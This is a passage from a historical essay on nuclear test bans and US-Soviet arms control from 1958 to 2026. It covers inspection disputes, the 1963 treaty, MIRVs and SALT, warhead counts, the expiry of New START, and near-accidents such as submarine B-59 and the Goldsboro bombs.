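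The experts concluded that a control system was feasible, but their estimates for underground tests relied on Rainier, a single small test. The United States carried out several more underground explosions in October 1958, and the new data showed that small explosions would be much harder to identify with the system than the experts had thought. The White House published this finding in January 1959.

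The Panel on Seismic Improvement, a group of scientists advising the US government, suggested ways to restore some of the lost ability to detect tests. Replacing each post's 10 seismometers with about 100 would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times as strong relative to the background. Unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake regions would help much more, but a great many would be needed, including on Soviet territory.

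That year American physicists also calculated that a country could reduce a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were using new science to reopen a settled question. Opponents of a ban publicized the findings, but the monitoring difficulties were real. Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, conclude that the most important technical issues in monitoring a complete ban became apparent between 1958 and 1963.

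### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Treaty talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and within days the three nuclear powers had stopped testing. They had hurried to finish their tests first. The United States carried out 77 in 1958, the Soviet Union 34 and Britain five, more than in any earlier year.

The moratorium had no treaty text and no inspectors. Each government had announced that it would stop testing. It still lasted almost three years, although France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

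The negotiators came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. The United States proposed banning every test except underground ones below a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which American scientists equated with roughly 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this on the condition that everyone also voluntarily suspend the smaller tests. The leaders were due to discuss the remaining disputes, including the number of inspections, at a summit in Paris. Two weeks before it opened, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

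At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and two days after announcing that it would. It carried out 59 tests that year, including the 50-megaton explosion over the Arctic. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union did, and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, still the most in any year.

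The Joint Chiefs correctly predicted in 1954 that the Soviet Union would abandon a testing halt when it suited, and the Soviets must have spent months preparing to carry out so many tests so quickly. But there is no good evidence that either superpower tested secretly during the moratorium, so the Chiefs' prediction of covert cheating is unproven. The Soviet Union also did not break a treaty, since there was none.

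### The dispute over yearly inspections

By the end of 1962 both superpowers had completed large series of tests, and a complete ban again depended on inspections. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a declassified American government history, describes the disagreement. The United States held that seismometers could not identify a significant number of underground events, so inspectors had to visit some of them each year. The Soviet Union held that countries could detect violations with their own equipment. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspection as espionage.

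In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. He believed American representatives had hinted they would accept about that many. The United States was asking for eight to ten, and in February 1963 it came down to seven. Khrushchev had already had to persuade his colleagues to accept three, and he refused to go higher.

Suppose that seismometers recorded 50 unidentified events in the Soviet Union in a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which events to visit at random. They would have had about a 28% chance of visiting at least one of the tests with three inspections, and about a 55% chance with seven.

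Four more inspections could have nearly doubled the risk of getting caught, but even seven would have left a cheater with reasonable odds of escaping detection. Both figures rest on the doubtful assumption that an inspector who reached the right area would find proof. But spies and satellites could have helped inspectors choose where to go, and a 28% risk might have been enough to deter a government that valued the treaty. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty, and many senators thought seven inspections too few.

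### Ten days in Moscow

Because the treaty left out underground tests, each government could use its own equipment to check for violations, without sending inspectors into the other's territory. Explosions in the air release debris that aircraft can collect, and those under water make sounds that travel across oceans. Satellites could detect explosions in space, and the United States launched its first pair for that purpose in October 1963.

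This solution had been available for years. Eisenhower suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made similar offers in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected these proposals, partly because they would let the arms race continue underground. At least four years of the delay therefore had causes beyond the difficulty of detecting underground tests.

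By the summer of 1963, both superpowers had learned a great deal from their recent atmospheric tests, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China had given him another reason to improve relations with the West. On 2 July he said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialed a treaty ten days later.

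The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, including explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. It has no expiry date, but a country can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Each of the three original parties can veto amendments.

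The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October 1963. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy promised to continue a vigorous program of underground tests, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing and improve detection of foreign tests.

### Testing, fallout and weapons after 1963

The table counts American and Soviet tests, leaving out the 24 that Britain carried out jointly with the United States in Nevada.

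| Years | United States | Soviet Union | Combined average per year | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1958 | 145 | 65 | 53 | Mostly above ground |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Moratorium |
| 1961–1962 | 106 | 138 | 122 | Mostly above ground |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 47 | Nearly all underground |
| 1964–1970 | 314 | 110 | 61 | Underground |
| 1971–1980 | 207 | 235 | 44 | Underground |
| 1981–1990 | 149 | 149 | 30 | Underground |

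The treaty did not reduce the number of tests. The superpowers averaged 43 a year from 1951 to 1962, including the moratorium, and 54 a year from 1964 to 1975. About two-thirds of all their tests came after 1963.

The treaty did move American and Soviet nuclear tests underground. The two countries had exploded more than 400 devices in the air, under water or in space before the treaty, and they stopped doing so afterward. Some underground tests still leaked radioactive material. In January 1965, a Soviet explosion meant to dig a reservoir sent debris as far as Japan, in apparent breach of the treaty.

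France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but their tests after 1963 released only about 30 megatons together. United Nations scientists estimate that all atmospheric tests released about 440 megatons, so more than nine-tenths came before the treaty. They also estimate that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly 5% of the dose from natural sources. It had fallen to less than a tenth of that peak by the end of the century.

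The superpowers might have paused atmospheric testing in 1963 even without a treaty, because they had just completed large series of tests. But they probably would not have stopped for good, since they went on developing warheads for decades and testing them in the atmosphere would have been cheaper than drilling shafts for underground tests.

Underground testing met most of the weapons designers' needs. In 1971 the United States exploded a bomb of nearly five megatons beneath an Alaskan island to develop a warhead for missile defense, and both it and the Soviet Union used underground tests to develop warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. The treaty did prevent them from studying how explosions high in the atmosphere affect radar and radio, and from testing at very high yields, though giant bombs had little military use by then.

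### A health measure or a first step

Burr and Montford suggest in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the treaty was a major public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests. In their introduction for the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, they also call it a deeper failure. The negotiators had not achieved the complete ban that supporters of a ban wanted, and the treaty helped the arms race along by making underground testing routine. It may also have weakened the pressure for a complete ban, since fallout had been the protesters' most visible grievance.

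The test counts strongly support this view, but the treaty may have had more effect on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, argues that it did little to limit the superpowers but helped slow the spread of the bomb by making tests much more expensive. Countries also had many other reasons to do without nuclear weapons, and the added cost did not stop India, which had signed the treaty, from testing underground in 1974.

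Others see the treaty as the start of arms control. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, call it a tentative and risky but promising first step. The two superpowers had accepted a limit that each could check with its own equipment, and they verified compliance the same way in their 1972 missile agreement. The preamble to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty also refers to the test ban and its aim of ending all tests.

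That makes it plausible that the 1963 treaty helped later negotiators, but not that they needed it. Better relations after the Cuban missile crisis could have produced both the test ban and the agreements that followed. Satellite photography would also have made missiles easier to count even without the treaty.

The treaty ended the governance lag for fallout from the superpowers' tests, but not for nuclear war. It came a little over nine years after the Bravo test had made the danger of fallout impossible to ignore.

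### From the threshold treaty to 2026

The next limit on American and Soviet testing was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, which prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides said in 1976 that they would observe the treaty, but it did not take effect until December 1990. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that accusations of Soviet cheating held it up in the Senate.

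Much of that dispute came from differences in geology. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock beneath the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. In 1988, twenty-five years after the two governments had failed to agree on a handful of inspections, each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site.

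The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, and the United States in 1992. Negotiators in Geneva then drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Their conference required consensus but ended in August 1996 without reaching it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes. The assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, just over 51 years after Hiroshima.

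Thirty years later, the treaty had still not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

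Countries have mostly behaved as if the ban applied. They have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, and only North Korea has openly tested since 1998. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, with 293 of its 321 planned stations certified by the end of 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, which runs the network. But the treaty does not allow on-site inspections until it enters into force.

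That gap matters for very small explosions. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the available seismic data are inconclusive and the network may be unable to tell whether such an event was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. The experts of 1958 had the same difficulty with much larger explosions.

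President Trump ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in autumn 2025. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that he had given the order to the wrong department and that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing by October 2026. On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

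## Arms control after 1963 and the weapons it did not catch

None of the testing treaties limited how many nuclear weapons a country could own, but other agreements eventually did. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, and by 2011 governance had caught up enough that American and Russian inspectors were counting the warheads on each other's missiles. Most of the limits, however, applied to kinds of weapons that had existed for more than a decade, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired on 5 February 2026.

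### Inspectors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, leaves the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry with governments, whereas the Baruch Plan would have put them under an international authority. The agency grew out of President Eisenhower's proposal, in a December 1953 speech, to share nuclear material for peaceful uses. It promotes nuclear power and medicine, and sends inspectors to check that countries are not turning civilian material into bombs. Lilienthal's consultants had considered a system of national plants and international inspectors in 1946 and rejected it as unworkable.

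The inspectors' work is mostly accounting. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. The agency assumes that a country might be able to make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It tries to detect the loss of that much material early enough for other governments to react.

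At first, the IAEA inspected only the plants and material that governments chose to submit, often as a condition of buying them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made inspections much more common. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. They kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty recognized five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, with no deadline. France and China did not join until 1992.

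In practice, governments decided where inspectors went. Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that this weakness became obvious in the 1990s, when the IAEA discovered that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons program. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access. The protocol came forty years after the agency's founding and binds only the 140 or so countries that have accepted it.

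### Why so few countries built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had just given him a study naming eight countries that might acquire them within ten years, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the CIA listed ten more countries with both the potential and the incentives to follow.

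Only three countries have acquired nuclear weapons since then: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on their territory. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and few people in 1963 would have predicted such a small number.

The contrast is a little less dramatic than it looks, because the CIA did not predict that all ten countries on its list would build bombs. It is also hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, and argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. The United States promised to defend allies that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Supplier countries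 began restricting exports of sensitive equipment in 1974. Later the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

The treaty still mattered because it let a country show its neighbors that it was not building a bomb, which made it safer for them not to build one either. It also took effect before most of the feared spread could happen. In 1968, when the atomic bomb was almost 23 years old, only six countries had one, counting Israel, which had secretly built its first the year before.

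Washington and Moscow cooperated on nonproliferation because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons and neither had to give up any of its own. They found it much harder to agree on limits to their own arsenals.

### The treaties between Washington and Moscow

The table lists the main agreements. The weapons' ages are approximate because each treaty covered several weapons. Medium-range missiles, for example, dated from the 1950s, but the Soviet missile that led to the 1987 treaty was only about 11 years old.

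| Agreement | What it limited | Age of the weapon at signing | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two sites each for defense against long-range missiles | About 10 years or less (Moscow's defenses, built in the 1960s) | US withdrawal, 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines | 15 years (first intercontinental missile test, 1957) | Expired in 1977 |
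| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 11 years (Soviet SS-20, deployed from 1976) | US withdrawal, 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each | 21 years (MIRVs, deployed from 1970) | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | 40 years (MIRVs) | Expired in 2026 |

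SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. In arms control, "strategic" weapons are those with the range to reach the other superpower's homeland.

The 1972 agreements needed no inspectors because each country used satellites to photograph the other's silos, shipyards and radars. Both promised not to hide these sites or interfere with the satellites. This worked because a missile silo takes many months to dig and stays in one place. But relying on satellites meant that the two governments could limit only what satellites could photograph.

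The INF Treaty was the first to allow on-site inspections on a large scale. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors since 1946, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them within three years of becoming its leader in 1985. But the treaty let each side remove the nuclear warheads from its missiles and keep them.

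START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked that individual missiles carried no more than that. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and their hosts opened its nose to show the warheads, which stayed under covers. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. A treaty could therefore limit the warheads inside a missile, but the superpowers did not agree to such limits until more than twenty years after they began putting several warheads on each missile.

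### MIRVs and the SALT talks

A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a small maneuvering stage called a bus. After the main rockets burn out, the bus points itself at the first target and releases a warhead. It then changes its speed and direction slightly before each later release, so that each warhead falls on a different target.

American engineers developed the idea for MIRVs in the early 1960s, according to *The Origin of MIRV*, and President Johnson authorized a program in January 1965. Officials usually justified it as a way to overwhelm the missile defenses the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. But in *Why MIRV?*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes McNamara's 1967 explanation that more and smaller warheads would not only exhaust Soviet defenses but also suit the targets better. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter told senators in 1969 that MIRVs were a response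 to scattered targets, not to missile defense. If he was right, a ban on missile defenses would not have removed the main reason for building MIRVs.

MIRVs were much easier to ban before anyone had finished testing them. Radar and other sensors could detect several warheads separating during a test flight, and no military would rely on a system it had never flown. A ban on test flights could therefore have worked without inspectors, much as Fermi and Rabi had suggested for the hydrogen bomb. Once the tests were over, verifying a ban would require looking inside the missiles. A senator who supported a ban explained in the Congressional Record that surveillance could accurately count Soviet launchers but not the warheads inside each missile.

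*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) tells the story from American records. State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons in January 1967, and McNamara also opposed MIRVs because he expected the Soviet Union to copy them. Johnson's government spent the summer of 1968 preparing for arms talks, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved its negotiating position only after the first MIRV test, on 16 August. Four days later, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson could not start the talks that autumn. Raymond Garthoff, an American official who worked on the talks, believed that Johnson would otherwise have been prepared to propose banning both MIRVs and missile defenses.

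Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, but his government did not open exploratory talks until November. The United States had flown seven MIRV tests by June and planned 21 more over the following year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970 and deployed its first missiles with MIRVs that year. The chance to ban MIRVs simply, by stopping test flights, had lasted less than two years, and SALT I came almost two years after it ended.

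#### The argument over a test ban in 1969

Many people saw the problem in time. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, asked Nixon in April 1969 to propose an immediate halt to MIRV tests, and about forty other senators supported him. In July and August, the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on the weapon, and its report discussed the "point of no return". The Senate later voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate freeze on new offensive and defensive missiles.

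Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and chief negotiator at SALT, was the leading advocate within the government. He wanted both countries to "stop where we are", with no more launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defenses. He told Nixon's National Security Council that if the talks left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency also warned that the Soviet Union had more to gain from MIRVs in the long run because its missiles were bigger. It calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9 missiles with eight warheads each could attack the American silos with 3,200 warheads.

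General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued against a halt to MIRV testing in a memorandum of 1 August 1969 (*Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*). He thought the Soviet Union might find ways to test MIRVs without American sensors detecting them, and he reminded the defense secretary that the Soviets had abandoned the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961. He wanted MIRVs to offset some 300 launchers that the Soviet Union was already building. He also argued that Soviet officials would be suspicious of an American offer to stop testing if they thought the United States had already proved the technology.

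Wheeler's last point was strong, and every further test made it stronger. But he also argued that the United States would have little chance of telling how many deployed Soviet missiles carried MIRVs. That was a reason to hurry, because the United States would have to rely on watching tests.

Nixon refused to let Smith propose a ban. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had warned him that a moratorium would limit his options, and both men hoped that MIRVs would restore some of the superiority the United States was losing as the Soviet Union built more missiles. Congress wanted a proposal, so in April 1970 Nixon and Kissinger offered one they expected Moscow to reject. It would have banned testing and deploying MIRVs, but not making them, and it required on-site inspections. Under those terms the United States, which had nearly finished its tests, could have stockpiled the weapons,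 while the Soviet Union could not have tested any. The Soviet delegation proposed instead to ban making and deploying MIRVs but allow testing, with no inspections. Smith later wrote, in a passage Krepon quotes, that a cynic might suspect the two sides of cooperating to keep MIRVs while appearing to oppose them.

#### SALT I and the warheads of the 1970s

SALT I limited missile launchers but not MIRVs. The ceilings Kieninger gives favored the Soviet Union, with 1,607 land-based and 740 submarine launchers against 1,054 and 656 for the United States. But the White House was counting warheads, and in June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, told Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the United States would have about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700.

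The United States went on to put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, for a total of some 6,600 warheads on 1,046 missiles. Because SALT I counted launchers, its count would have been the same if each missile had carried only one warhead.

The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, limited the missile defenses that MIRVs were supposed to defeat, but the United States continued to deploy MIRVs. In March 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a Senate committee that the country would not need MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defenses. He then said that the United States was preparing in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

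The American lead lasted only four or five years. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973. Kieninger dates their deployment on land-based missiles to 1974, and *The Origin of MIRV* dates it to 1975. The Soviet Union then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In June 1972, Kissinger had assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads while the agreement lasted. But in March 1973 he told a colleague that without limits on Soviet MIRVs "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". He tried to persuade the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger privately admitted that the American position was so cynical that it embarrassed him.

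In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept this limit and also counted bombers with cruise missiles toward it, but the US Senate never approved the treaty. The first ratified limit on the warheads themselves was START I, which the two countries signed almost 23 years after the first MIRV test. This agreement lag was longer than the eighteen years from Hiroshima to the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

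Kieninger calls the decision to keep MIRVs a self-defeating mistake, and the events of the 1970s support him. It is less certain that Nixon could have obtained a ban, because he never made a serious offer and nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted one. The Soviet proposal of 1970 would have allowed testing, which suggests that the Soviet Union wanted to catch up first. The best time for a ban was probably before August 1968, when neither country had flown a MIRV and a ban would have left them equal. Even then, the pace of the technology left little time to agree on one, and the Nixon administration deliberately used up what remained.

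### Warhead numbers from 1950 to 2026

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives official totals for most of the years below. These totals include short-range weapons and warheads in storage, which no treaty with Moscow limited.

| Year | US warheads | Arms control at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | No limits |
| 1962 | 25,540 | No limits |
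| 1967 | 31,255 (peak) | Partial Test Ban Treaty in force |
| 1972 | 26,516 | SALT I signed |
| 1974 | 28,537 | SALT I in force |
| 1980 | 24,104 | SALT II signed but not ratified |
| 1989 | 22,217 | INF Treaty in force |
| 1994 | 10,979 | START I signed, about to take effect |
| 2003 | 10,027 | START I in force |
| 2010 | 5,066 | New START signed |
| 2023 | 3,748 | New START in force, Russian participation suspended |

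The American stockpile grew a hundredfold in 17 years and peaked five years before the first treaty on missiles. During the 1970s the United States added thousands of MIRVs, but the total fell slightly because it also retired older and shorter-range weapons. So a falling total could hide rapid growth in the weapons that could reach the Soviet Union fastest.

Soviet numbers peaked much later than American ones. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak world total at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, fourteen years after SALT I. The United States had 23,317 that year, and most of the rest were Soviet.

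At the beginning of 2026 nine countries had about 12,187 warheads, 83% fewer than at the peak. The dates of the cuts do not fit very well with treaties as the cause. The American stockpile fell by half between 1989 and September 1994, but START I took effect only that December. By then the Cold War was over, and in 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev had each announced large cuts in short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty. In the nine years after START I took effect, the American stockpile fell by less than a tenth. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often attribute the reduction to recent agreements, although most of it happened in the 1990s.

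The treaties also reduced the number of intercontinental weapons ready to launch, made it harder for either country to reverse its cuts quickly, and gave each an accurate picture of the other's forces. Better political relations made both the treaties and the unilateral cuts possible.

### How the limits ended

Even an agreed limit can disappear. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after thirty years, because President George W. Bush wanted to build defenses against missiles from countries such as North Korea. The next day, Russia declared that it would no longer be bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had not yet taken effect. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a 2010 US plan to remove MIRVs from the country's land-based missiles to reduce the incentive for either side to strike first.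 The United States carried out the removal without the treaty, while Russia kept MIRVs on its own land-based missiles.

The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019. The United States accused Russia of deploying a cruise missile with a forbidden range, Russia denied it, and both left the treaty. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile at Ukraine, the Oreshnik, which the treaty would have banned because of its range. The missile carried conventional warheads. It can also carry nuclear ones, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, and it releases at least six warheads.

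New START weakened in stages before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine but promised to respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so it ended on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited either country's long-range missiles or its defenses against them.

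Putin had offered to keep to the limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement. President Trump declined, and his secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that would include China (Arms Control Association 2026, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*). China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. It has about 620 warheads, while the United States has about 3,700 and Russia about 4,400 available for military use. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

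Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. No negotiations had started by early December. The Arms Control Association points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, had already made the statement about nuclear war in 2022, and that the five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

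The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired years ago. The number available for military use reached about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than Kristensen and Korda estimated a year earlier. That number has risen for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), so the increase began well before New START expired. China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though it does not yet have missiles for all of them.

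MIRVs have also spread to all five of the nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, and India, Pakistan and North Korea are developing them. MIRVs are also the quickest way for the United States and Russia to expand their arsenals. The United States keeps about 1,930 warheads in reserve. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the United States could put more of these on its existing launchers, while Russia could load more warheads onto each missile as it modernizes. Each country can still count the other's silos by satellite, but without New START neither has inspectors to count the warheads inside.

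## How dangerous the years without limits were

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though the superpowers had no treaty limiting their tests for the first 18 years and none limiting their missiles for nearly 27. One could conclude that a long governance lag is tolerable.

That conclusion holds only if the risk was low all along, and survival is weak evidence of that because a world facing a high risk can also survive by luck. The times when something went wrong are better evidence because they show how many safeguards failed and how many were left.

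### The Cuban missile crisis and the submarine B-59

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. After an American spy plane photographed the missile bases on 14 October, President Kennedy blockaded the island and prepared an invasion. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

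Kennedy had to decide without some of the most important facts. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and US intelligence never detected them. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invading army. The American crews enforcing the blockade also did not know that four Soviet submarines in the area each carried a nuclear torpedo.

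One of these submarines, B-59, surfaced among American ships and aircraft on the night of 27 October because its batteries had run down. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. In a 1997 talk translated by the National Security Archive (2022), Arkhipov described searchlights, aircraft 20 to 30 meters overhead, destroyers cutting across their path and more than 300 shells from automatic cannon. The lights blinded Savitsky, who could not understand what was happening.

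Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

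The evidence about B-59 is less certain than the Archive's director suggested in 2002, when he said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported. Ketov was not aboard the submarine, and none of the crew members who confirmed the order had witnessed the exchange on the tower. In his talk, Arkhipov did not mention a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. He said that it became clear within a couple of minutes that the aircraft was firing past the submarine, but that a captain in Savitsky's place could have instinctively dived and assumed he was at war. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 omits the incident. The Archive thinks the commanders were hiding it, but they could also have left it out because it was less dramatic than later accounts suggest.

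A nuclear explosion at sea would have put Kennedy under great pressure to retaliate, though it might not have led to attacks on cities. Even in Arkhipov's guarded account, for a minute or two a captain with a nuclear torpedo could not tell whether he was under attack.

### The bombs at Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in midair near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. At the time, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

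One of the bombs went through almost its entire firing sequence. The historian Wellerstein (2013) describes the steps in *The final switch*, using material from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming and firing systems. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have pulled from the cockpit, which let a generator power the bomb as it fell. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. One last switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe", so the bomb did not explode.

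The switch worked as designed. But Sandia engineers knew of more than thirty incidents in which such switches had operated by accident. On the second bomb, the impact turned the switch to "armed", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). That bomb was not close to exploding, because its parachute had not opened, its high-voltage battery had not started, and the impact had damaged the switch's contacts.

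The military already had a program to remove the cords that pulled out the pins, but it had not reached these bombs. The United States kept flying armed bombers for another seven years. It stopped after one crashed in Greenland in January 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

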